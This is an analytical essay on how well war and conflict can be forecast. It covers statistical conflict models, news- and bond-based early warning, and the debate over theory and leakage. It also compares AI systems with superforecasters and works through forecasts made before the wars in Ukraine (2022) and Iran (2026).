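Over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder had a smaller error than VIEWS in 62% of about 6,000 grid squares, though many of the gains were small. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 squares actually had that many. Much of ShapeFinder's advantage came from cases like this, in which VIEWS predicted too much violence. When deaths in a zone more than tripled, both systems predicted far too few. Schincariol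 acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because ShapeFinder targeted a six-month horizon and VIEWS a 36-month one.

Mittermaier and colleagues report contrary evidence. Their tree-based models use all the data the competition supplied, including geography, population and climate. One part of each model estimates whether anyone will die in a square, and another estimates how many. Their main model beat the best simple benchmark in every test on past years.

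| Year | Tree-based model (CRPS) | Best simple benchmark (CRPS) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The scores are several times worse in 2021 and 2022 because far more people died. Across the six years, the model's score and the number of deaths have a correlation of 0.99998. A few battles that no model predicted can therefore hide any skill a model shows elsewhere.

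The scoring also partly explains the small margins. Suppose a square has a 1% chance of 100 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Always forecasting zero gives an average CRPS of 1. A perfect forecaster, who states the 1% chance exactly, scores 0.99. Recognising the danger improves the score by only 1%, although an aid agency would find the warning very useful.

These results fit the plateau that Chadefaux proposed as a sign that there is a limit to how well war can be predicted, since hundreds of extra variables have improved forecasts by only a few percentage points. But the systems use much the same news-based death counts and slow-changing statistics, so they could all be missing the same information, such as what commanders have ordered.

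### What the scores leave out

No conflict deaths occur in 87% of country-months, and violence tends to continue where it has already occurred. Schincariol's method, ShapeFinder, makes forecasts only for zones with deaths in the previous 12 months, so it cannot forecast the roughly 10% of later deaths that occur elsewhere.

Schincariol points out that forecasting zero is the best way to keep the error low in such places, even though policymakers most want warnings about them. If there is a 1% chance of 100 deaths, the single-number forecast with the smallest average error is zero. The one with the smallest average squared error is 1, which would alarm almost no one.

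Mittermaier and colleagues report, for example, that their model gave one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, less than a 1% chance of any deaths in 2018, but a significant number of people died there. The model also raised the risk for squares around active conflicts but could not predict which of them the fighting would reach.

The records contain few wars between states. UCDP's category of state-based conflict includes them, but most of its cases are governments fighting rebels. The grid-level contests covered only Africa and the Middle East, so their scores don't measure how well a model would have tracked the front line in Ukraine. At the country level, a forecaster can do well on Ukraine in 2024 by expecting the war to continue. PRIO's list of the ten countries likely to have the most battle deaths in 2026 did not include Iran, where war began on 28 February.

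## Can these systems foresee a new war?

Warnings are most useful for countries that have been at peace for years, but recent death counts don't help predict an outbreak there. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting an outbreak in such a country the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021).

Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever a country has a conflict death after at least one month without any. Right after a conflict ends, the chance of a new outbreak is close to 40%, and almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous fighting. Once a country has gone ten years without a conflict death, the risk is about 0.2% a month. Mueller and Rauh treat these long-peaceful countries as the hard cases.

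### What newspapers add

Mueller and Rauh's model uses more than four million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two services that collect news from abroad. A topic model finds words that tend to appear together and groups them into 30 topics. Nobody chooses the topics in advance, but most are easy to recognise. One gives a lot of weight to "troop" and "deploy", and another to "export" and "tariff". For every country and month, they calculate how much of the coverage belongs to each topic.

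The model also uses three numbers that describe the country's history: the time since its last conflict death, since its last month with at least 50 deaths, and since its last month with at least 500. A random forest, which consists of many decision trees, turns all this into a probability. Each tree sorts past cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. In one example, the first question is whether newspapers have recently written little about the country's international relations. Outbreaks followed 4.1% of the months when this was true and 1.9% of the others. The forest averages the results of all its trees.

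Mueller and Rauh tested the model as if they were using it live. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they trained it only on the news and deaths recorded up to that point.

| Data given to the model | AUC, all outbreaks | AUC, after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

History is almost useless for forecasting the hard cases because their histories are much the same, but news coverage still helps tell them apart. Newspapers write almost twice as much about terrorism before a hard-case outbreak as in peaceful months, and less about trade, transport and the economy. Adding political institutions, child mortality, wars in neighbouring countries or the prices of 60 commodities did not reliably improve the forecasts. The AUC in the hard cases was 0.73 with a one-year horizon.

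These results show that some outbreaks in peaceful countries are foreseeable, but the forecasts would be of limited use to a government. An outbreak in this study can be a single death in a terrorist attack, which is far short of a war. Nearly all the alarms would also be false. In 10,000 hard-case months there are about 20 outbreaks. A model with an AUC of 0.79 might catch nine of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the peaceful months, or about 1,000, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

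Mueller and Rauh argue that alarms this unreliable can still be worth acting on, depending on what prevention costs and how well it works. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs $2 million, that the response works half the time when an outbreak is coming, and that each outbreak prevented saves $1 billion. Responding to all of these alarms would cost about $2 billion and save $4.5 billion. If the response worked only one time in ten, it would save $0.9 billion, less than the cost, and the government should act only on the highest risks.

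Civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths raise the same difficulty. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh, 2016) describes an earlier news-based model that caught almost 90% of them a year ahead but wrongly flagged 20% of the other cases. Because such a war begins in about 2% of country-years, only about one warning in 12 was correct. Mueller and Rauh suspect this is why governments tend to wait until people are dying. They estimate that waiting reduces the number of interventions needed to prevent one war only from about five to about three, and by then prevention is much harder.

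To stop models from simply forecasting zero in quiet places, Schincariol suggests giving them a large reward for correctly forecasting an onset there, while still scoring them on their error in active conflict zones.

### Does theory help?

In 2020 the political scientists Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis published a forecasting model of civil war onset based on theories of how conflicts escalate and de-escalate. They reported an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months, and wrote that their model "consistently and sometimes dramatically outperforms" four more mechanical alternatives. They also preregistered a list of the 30 countries most at risk and later checked it against events.

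In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) reran Blair and Sambanis's analysis and reported three kinds of mistake. Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the competing models incorrectly. They had scored their forecasts for the first half of 2016 by whether a country was at war rather than whether a war had started there, which can give credit for wars already under way. They had also calculated the AUC from smoothed curves. When Beger and colleagues corrected these mistakes, several of the competing models beat the theory-based model.

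The dispute over smoothing matters when wars are few. The raw curve that plots wars caught against false alarms rises in steps, one for each onset in the test. Smoothing replaces the steps with a curve of an assumed shape. If a test contains ten onsets, moving one of them from the middle of the model's ranking to the top raises the AUC by 0.05, which is more than the gap between Blair and Sambanis's two headline scores. An assumption about the curve's shape can therefore easily change which model comes first.

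Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, replied that the case against them rested entirely on a subjective preference for unsmoothed curves, and that the other criticisms were misguided or made no difference. Their extended analysis found that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures, which is a weaker claim than they made in 2020. Both sides agree that the ranking depends on the choice of curve, so the exchange gives little reason to believe that theory improves forecasts by much, or that it harms them. They also agree that forecasting is a good way to test theories.

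Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, doubt that contests of this kind test theories well. They forecast violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders, for each season of 2020 and each map square about 55 km across. One explanation attributes this violence to drought and lost farmland, and another to poor government and weak local institutions.

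When Mittermaier and Gottwick left out data on past violence, variables about government and about the environment both improved the forecasts, and the environmental ones helped more. When they included past violence, neither set made a real difference. Rerunning the same model with a different random start often changed the score more than adding a theory's variables did. They then used a technique from game theory to divide each of the full model's forecasts among its inputs. Government counted for considerably more than the environment, so two reasonable methods ranked the theories in opposite orders.

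Mittermaier and Gottwick explain that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government, so a forecaster who has last season's death counts gains little from knowing the causes. This fits Chadefaux and Schincariol's finding that recent violence alone often forecasts as well as anything else. The reasoning doesn't apply to a country with no recent violence, where theory should matter most. For such countries, Mittermaier and Gottwick say only that broader models might detect the warning signs.

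More background data can also involve a trade-off. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) groups linked violent events into clusters and finds three broad types of conflict. As forecasts of a conflict's type become more certain, forecasts of its death toll, duration and geographic spread become less certain.

Theory can also help identify causes of war that a government can change, a use that accuracy scores do not measure. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017), in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, expect theory to remain essential for this purpose, while data-driven models dominate early warning. Newspaper coverage of tariffs, for example, may help predict an outbreak of war, but changing the coverage would not prevent one.

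Advanced algorithms have not clearly done better than theory. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) re-examined papers in leading political science journals that claimed machine learning predicted civil war much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each factor a fixed weight. None of the claims held up because of leakage, which means the tests used information a forecaster could not have had.

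Most of the leaks came from the way gaps in the data were filled. Researchers often estimate a missing figure, such as a poor country's income, from the figures they have. Three of the papers tested their models on data whose gaps had been filled using the training and test years together, so the models had indirect access to the years they were supposed to predict. A fourth used inputs that were close stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers.

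### When the causes change

Even a fair test on past data can mislead if the causes of conflict change afterwards. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the Political Instability Task Force's model over a longer period than its designers had and found that its accuracy varied a great deal. Accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years the designers had used to check the model, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

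The model relied heavily on one warning sign, a partly democratic government with politics split into hostile factions. The Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 struck autocracies instead, but Bowlsby and colleagues found that those uprisings were not the only reason for the decline in the model's accuracy. A model of nonviolent uprisings had similar problems, and so did the model behind PRIO's forecasts to 2050. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

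The designers may also have been lucky with their test period. Cranmer and Desmarais warn in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* that when researchers test many models on the same held-back years, the best one may have scored well because of quirks in those years. They recommend that each new study use fresh test data. In either case, a government that adopted the model in 2010 would have expected more accuracy than it got.

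Retraining a model every month, as Mueller and Rauh do, lets it adapt to a new pattern, but only after the pattern has caused some outbreaks. Thousands of extra cases from the 1990s would not have trained a model to recognize what would bring down governments in 2011.

### So few wars between states

These systems adapt most slowly when forecasting wars between states, because there are so few to learn from. Cranmer and Desmarais estimate that more than a million wars between pairs of states could have happened since 1816 and that fewer than 1,000 did. Even that count overstates the number of separate wars, since it includes a world war once for every pair of enemies.

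Some trace modern attempts to forecast war to a 2000 study by Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng. Its neural network correctly predicted 17% of conflicts between states, while a conventional logistic regression predicted none. Beck, King and Zeng (2004), in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, later defended their explanation that the causes of conflict have tiny effects for the vast majority of pairs of states. A shift in the military balance has almost no effect on the risk of war between Indonesia and Bolivia, but it could matter a lot between India and Pakistan. A model that gives the shift one fixed weight for all pairs will underestimate its effect where it is dangerous. A neural network can give it a large effect in some pairs and almost none in others.

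Later researchers looked beyond individual pairs of states to the wider network of their relations. *Triangulating War* trained a model on fatal disputes between 1816 and 1990 and tested it on each year from 1991 to 2001. Adding measures of that network raised the AUC in every test year. But a fatal dispute can be a border clash with a handful of deaths, and a high AUC is easy to get when most pairs are peaceful. When Cranmer and Desmarais plotted the curve for their best model of war, most of the area under it depended on a line drawn through fewer than ten cases.

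It would be hard to prove that one of these models works, because new wars between states are rare. Since the Cold War, about one has begun every two years, so a ten-year test would contain about five. A model that predicts half of all wars on average would have a 19% chance of predicting at least four of those five by luck. Measuring the share of wars it predicts to within ten percentage points would take about 100 wars, or nearly two centuries at that rate.

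### Early signals in newspapers and bond prices

One way around the shortage is to study older wars, which requires records from people who did not yet know what would happen. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from newspaper articles and compared it with all wars within and between countries since 1900. The number of conflict-related articles rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, he could predict the start of a war in the next few months with up to 85% confidence. His forecasts did better than existing methods on both the AUC and the Brier score. The warning signs appeared more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars.

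The figure of 85% is the best case and doesn't show how often the index raised false alarms. In an earlier abstract for a conference at the Oxford Internet Institute, Chadefaux reported forecasting over 70% of large wars, with false alarms in 16% of observations across 166 countries. If three of those countries were heading for a large war, the index would correctly flag about two and wrongly flag about 26, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. Such warnings are useful for deciding where to send more diplomats, but they don't show which of the 28 flagged countries are in real danger.

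Bond prices are another record of what people expected. Investors pay less for a government's bonds if they think it may soon have to pay for a war, so a sudden fall in the price when war breaks out suggests that they had not expected it. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, studied government bond yields around wars from 1816 to 2007. He concluded that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and reacted with surprise once it began. Their record did not improve over that period, despite the arrival of the telegraph, radio and spy satellites.

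In *Pricing Conflict Risk*, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) argue that a fall in bond prices when war breaks out doesn't necessarily show that investors misjudged the risk. Suppose a bond is worth $100 if peace is certain and $80 once war begins. In a crisis where investors correctly see a 30% chance of war, it trades at $94. If war comes, the price falls by $14, and if the crisis passes, it rises by $6. If three of ten such crises end in war, the falls total $42, and so do the gains from the other seven. The investors were right on average, but a researcher who looked only at the wars would see the price fall every time.

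Suppose instead that the investors had put the risk at 10%. The bond would trade at $98, and its price would fall by $54 in each of the three wars and rise by only $14 after each of the seven settlements. Telling accurate investors from complacent ones therefore requires data on crises that ended peacefully as well as on wars. These peaceful crises are the "shadow sample" that Gartzke said every set of wars has.

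The newspaper and bond findings are compatible. Tension can build visibly for a year while nobody can tell whether fighting will begin, or in which week. Governments that see a danger also have a chance to avoid it, so the wars that do happen will tend to be those whose risk people underestimated.

### Is there a ceiling?

Chadefaux proposed watching whether accuracy improves to tell whether forecasting errors come from weak models and data or from a limit in principle. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation and what researchers have found.

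| | If models and data are the problem | If outbreaks are unpredictable in principle | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, same data | Steady gains | Small gains that soon stop | Gains of a few percent for conflict deaths, and no substantial gain for civil war once leakage is removed |
| New kinds of data | Large gains, including on which crises end in war | Gains in spotting danger, but not in telling which crises end in war | News raises the AUC from 0.53 to 0.79 in long-peaceful countries, with little evidence on crises |
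| Place and timing | Both improve as data improve | Places at risk are easier to identify than dates | Places at risk are much easier to identify |
| Accuracy over the decades | Rises | Stays level | Level among bond investors, and falling for the instability model |

Most of the last column is consistent with a limit on how well war can be forecast, but poor data could produce much of the same pattern. For example, slow-changing variables are enough to make it easier to forecast where a war will start than when. The share of mountainous land, the example in Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), helps to distinguish Bolivia from Paraguay but not one year from the next. News changes from week to week, and it is the only addition in the table that made a large difference.

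That gain is the best evidence that new outbreaks are not pure chance. It doesn't refute Gartzke, who expected researchers to fail only at telling which dangerous situations end in war. The instability model's falling accuracy fits neither explanation neatly, because new data could have reduced the error, but those data did not exist until the world had changed.

Researchers usually attribute the difficulty of predicting war to several causes. According to a University of Konstanz summary of their essay in *Science*, Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann blame the complexity of world history and poor data, and think prediction is possible only within a very limited scope. Mittermaier and Gottwick list random components of conflict, a changing world and missing data. Neither account estimates how much of the error each cause explains.

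Chadefaux's project on patterns of conflict, described on his Trinity College Dublin staff page, aims to measure how predictable conflicts are. It compares the sequences of events that led up to past conflicts and sorts them into regular, chaotic and random behaviour. Regular sequences repeat, so a forecaster can learn them. Chaotic ones follow rules, but small differences at the start grow quickly, so only short-range forecasts work. Random ones have no pattern to learn. If most sequences before wars turned out to be random, more computing power would not help, though other kinds of data might.

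The project also uses diplomatic documents, which would allow a sharper test. A researcher could forecast each of a set of past crises twice, once from the newspapers of the day and once with the secret cables added. If the cables greatly improved the forecasts, much of the uncertainty would have come from what governments were hiding, and a well-placed spy could have reduced it. If the cables added little, chance or later decisions would be the likelier explanation. Governments tend to release such papers only after decades, so the test would cover crises of the last century but not of this one.

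## What did AI systems, markets and spies see before the wars in Ukraine and Iran?

Chadefaux's test has to wait for archives to open, but two recent wars allow a rougher version now. The American and British governments published their forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and traders and AI systems estimated the probability of an American attack on Iran before it came in 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when Russia invaded, but by late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions about world events.

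### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to a small group of people with unusually good records of prediction. He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems answer questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Its index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight earns 100 and a forecaster who always gives 50% earns 50. The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported these scores in October:

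| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary human forecast | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always forecasting 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The first two rows barely differ. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. An earlier post by the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November.

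However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones today, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

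A second contest avoids this problem because humans and machines answer the same questions in the same months. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", with the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

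Neither contest is mainly about war. The spring tournament's 297 questions covered 17 categories, and Metaculus gives Tesla's quarterly deliveries as a typical subject. A system could match the Pros on these questions and still be poor at predicting which crises will end in fighting.

Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from forecasts they are given. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the systems receive the current price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten the price it was given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

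### How a language model makes a forecast

Most of the successful systems wrap an ordinary language model in a program that takes it through the same stages.

1. The program breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and discards results that are old or irrelevant.
2. The model reads what is left and reasons about it. Metaculus's standard instructions ask it to state how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to. They remind it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.
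3. The program repeats this several times, often with models from different companies, and takes an average or median. If five runs give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 90%, the median is 30%, and the run that misread an article does no harm.
4. Many systems then correct the result for past errors in calibration.

The usual correction, called Platt scaling, is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)}}$$

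Here $p$ is the raw forecast, and the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the system's record on questions already settled. If the system's forecasts have been too close to 50%, $a$ will be above 1. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 60% becomes 65% and one of 80% becomes 89%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that this scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, and that the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025 called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others.

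Giving extra weight to the status quo makes sense for most questions, including those about crises, since most crises end without a war. But it also makes a system slow to recognise the exceptions. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a study in which language models revised their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived.

Developers cannot easily test how well a model would have forecast past wars, because a model trained on text from 2025 already knows that Russia invaded Ukraine. Telling it to pretend otherwise does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that pretend not to know an outcome and models that really don't know it. So nobody can say how well the systems of 2026 would have forecast the invasion of Ukraine, and the record of forecasts for that war comes from human analysts.

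### Ukraine: the plan was public

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded from satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources that Russia was preparing a large invasion. In early November President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to tell the Russians that Washington knew. Unusually, the American and British governments then published much of what they had learned.

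| Date | What they made public |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | An American assessment that Russia could attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops |
| 22 January 2022 | A British claim that Moscow wanted to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, with the name of a candidate |
| 3 February | An American claim that Russia planned to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext |
| 11 February | A White House warning that an invasion could begin any day |
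| 17 February | A British map of the likely invasion routes |
| 18 February | Biden's statement that he was convinced Putin had decided to attack |

Russia invaded on 24 February. The warnings were right about the scale of the attack and its main direction, towards Kyiv, but less exact about the day. American officials had told allies that it might come on 16 February.

Several allied governments doubted the warnings of a Russian invasion until the end. France's chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be so high that Russia would choose another option. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road. President Zelensky complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.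 Many officials also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

The French reasoning resembled bargaining theory. French analysts could see the troops too, and they inferred that Russia was using them to extract concessions because it would lose more from a war than it could gain. They were right about the losses but wrong to assume that Putin had made the same estimate. The Americans did better because they had evidence of what he planned, but they could not show allies all of it without endangering their sources.

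Statistical methods would not have predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fighting in the east of the country had killed relatively few people in 2021, so forecasts based on recent deaths, such as Conflictology, pointed to continued low-level fighting.

Publishing the plan deprived Russia of surprise and undermined some of its pretexts, but it did not prevent the war. Washington had revealed Russia's intentions, but Russia's worst mistake was about Ukraine's willingness and ability to fight, which was much harder to reveal because few people knew it. American officials themselves expected Kyiv to fall within days, so the agencies that best forecast the invasion were badly wrong about what would follow.

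### Iran: forecasts by date

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

The preparations were public. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering Storm* (2026) reported on 19 February that a second aircraft carrier and F-22 fighters were heading for the region, less than nine months after the United States and Israel had last bombed Iran. The same day, President Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days at most to reach a deal, according to DW's *US-Iran news* (2026). The purpose of the forces was less clear. Matthew Savill, quoted in RUSI's *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days, Trump says* (2026), estimated that the carrier groups could fly several hundred strike sorties a day for weeks, but asked what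 the build-up was for.

The best-known AI forecast came from VICO, a company that sells probabilities its models derive from news and expert judgments. VICO's *Notes on Iran* (2026), written just after the attack, reports that on 19 February its models gave an 89% probability to an American strike by 31 March. The strikes came nine days later. *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő, 2026), an article in the Hungarian magazine *HVG*, said VICO had foreseen the attack a month and a half ahead, but that was the time between the forecast and its deadline.

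Traders were betting on the same event at Polymarket, where a share pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The table combines VICO's figures with market prices from Verma's *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran* (2026) and from an anonymous tracking site (Persian Popoff's *Situation Report*, 2026, and *US Strikes Iran By...?*, 2026). The price for 19 February is the one VICO quoted.

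| Date in 2026 | Polymarket: US strike by 28 February | Polymarket: US strike by 31 March | VICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | – | 28% | – |
| 29 January | – | – | 40% within a month |
| 12 February | – | – | 76% by 31 March |
| 19 February | – | 63.5% | 89% by 31 March |
| 22 February | 20% | 57% | – |
| 25 February | 10% | 61% | – |

Traders expected a strike but misjudged the date. Rigzone's *Odds-On for USA to Strike Iran Before June* reported a market probability of 71% on 30 January, and the price for a strike by the end of June was still 69% on 25 February. Over that last week, the price for a strike by 28 February halved, as Iran's government called a deal "within reach" before talks in Geneva. Prices on 25 February implied a 10% chance of a strike by the end of the month, 37% in the first half of March, 22% between mid-March and the end of June, and a 31% chance of no strike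 by the end of June.

Trump's deadline of 10 to 15 days, set on 19 February, would have expired between 1 and 6 March, which probably explains why traders favoured early March. The attack came on 28 February. Forecasters had some reason to doubt that he would wait, because in June 2025 he had said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack Iran and then bombed it three days later.

Chatbots made the same mistake. On 25 February, an OECD database of AI incidents logged an exercise that pressed chatbots to predict the date of a US strike on Iran (*AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, 2026). AllMind AI's *AI forecasts possible US strike on Iran using public data* (2026) lists the answers. Grok named 28 February, ChatGPT 1 March and later 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Grok was exactly right, but the four chatbots together named eight of the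 nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so an attack on almost any day in that period would have made one of them appear to have foreseen it.

### How much credit does VICO deserve?

VICO's forecast of 76% on 12 February is more impressive than the 89%, because it came a week before Trump announced a deadline. The company published its numbers in weekly newsletters before the event. Verisk's 66% for early January came from a back-test, which shows what a model would have forecast rather than what anyone was told at the time.

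One success is still weak evidence that VICO's forecasts are better than Polymarket's. Suppose we had thought VICO's 89% and Polymarket's 63.5% were equally likely to be the right probability on 19 February. The strike was 0.89 / 0.635 = 1.4 times as likely if VICO was right, so our confidence in VICO should rise from 50% to 58%. If March had ended without a strike, it should have fallen to 23%. If VICO's numbers were always correct, it would take about 18 separate questions like this, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

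VICO's post reports no misses, so it doesn't provide those other questions. The company says its models achieve Brier scores below 0.15 in back-tests, and it offers details only to customers. Giving every crisis the 17% base rate would also score below 0.15, at 0.14.

VICO also states that Polymarket did not return above 50% until 27 February. The tracker's prices for a strike by 31 March contradict this, though the claim would fit the 15 March contract, which stood at 47% on 25 February. Comparisons between forecasters are easy to bias because a market may have a dozen contracts with different deadlines, and the writer chooses one afterwards.

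How a forecast defines an event can matter as much as its deadline. On 1 March VICO gave a 98.5% chance that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, while the Polymarket price was 35%. VICO's explanation is that traders were arguing over what counted as a closure, whereas its models treated the collapse in shipping as one. O'Connor describes the strait as effectively blockaded in late November, with a few tankers still getting through. VICO's forecast would have been more useful to a shipping company than the market price, though a trader who bet on it might still have lost money.

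### Traders who may have known

Some of the market's accuracy probably came from people with inside knowledge. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 28 February, traders bet large sums on an imminent attack. The strikes began at 06:15. A companion article by Overton (2026) for Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, reports that newly created accounts profited.

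In May 2026, CBS News reported a firm's finding that a group of suspect accounts had won 98% of their bets on the Iran war (*Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets*). In a June follow-up, it reported that analysts considered the timing and success rate likely signs of insider trading (*Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations*).

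The win rate alone is weak evidence. Someone who bets every day that there will be no war tomorrow, at 99 cents a share, will also win nearly every time, and an investigator who starts by looking for successful accounts will find high success rates. The timing is stronger evidence, because a share that would pay a dollar if a strike came by 28 February had cost about 10 cents three days earlier. Public signs such as unusual flights might have prompted some of the late bets, but that explanation would also have to account for why so much money moved in that particular hour.

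If insiders were trading, they were profiting from a government's private information, and Iran could have seen the price as easily as anyone else. Their bets also help show what kind of uncertainty forecasters faced. On the morning of the attack, many people in the chain of command already knew about the order, so the right source could have removed the uncertainty. Two weeks earlier, Trump may not have decided, and a price of about 60% could have been close to the best possible forecast.

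Inside trades also distort the record of markets as forecasters. A study that scores the final price before an event would credit the crowd with what a few people had been told, but a government could only have planned with the price from a week or a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. In that analysis, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

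AI systems that use market prices also pick up what insiders know, because their trades help set those prices. If an AI forecast, a market price and a panel of analysts' estimate all rose together, the three increases might therefore come from the same leak. Insider knowledge in market prices cannot explain VICO's forecasts in mid-February, which were well above the market's.

### Crises that passed

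Ukraine and Iran are the cases people remember because war came. Warnings were also loud in several crises that ended without one.

In early November 2022, news outlets reported that Saudi Arabia had shared intelligence with the United States about an imminent Iranian attack on the kingdom. Saudi and American forces in the region raised their alert level. No attack came, and in March 2023 Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed to restore diplomatic relations. Like the warning about Ukraine nine months earlier, this one rested on secret intelligence about a government's plans, so outsiders had no obvious way to tell which to believe.

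In September 2023, after gunmen killed a policeman in northern Kosovo, Serbia moved tanks and artillery towards the border. The White House called the deployment unprecedented and publicly urged Serbia to withdraw. Serbia reduced its forces within days and did not invade. A visible build-up and an American warning had also preceded the invasion of Ukraine, but they do not always mean war.

In January 2026, there were simultaneous crises over Greenland and Iran, both of which Trump had threatened. Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), a weekly summary of global risks, reported that he had ruled out taking Greenland by force but was calling military action against Iran possible. Five weeks later, Iran was under attack and Greenland was not.

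Suppose a forecaster had given an 89% chance of war in each of five crises: Ukraine, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Kosovo and Greenland. Two became wars, so the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.48, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. This shows how badly a forecaster who confidently predicts war can score when some crises pass without one. The five cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often crises become wars, and few people put the risk of an American invasion of Greenland as high as 89%.

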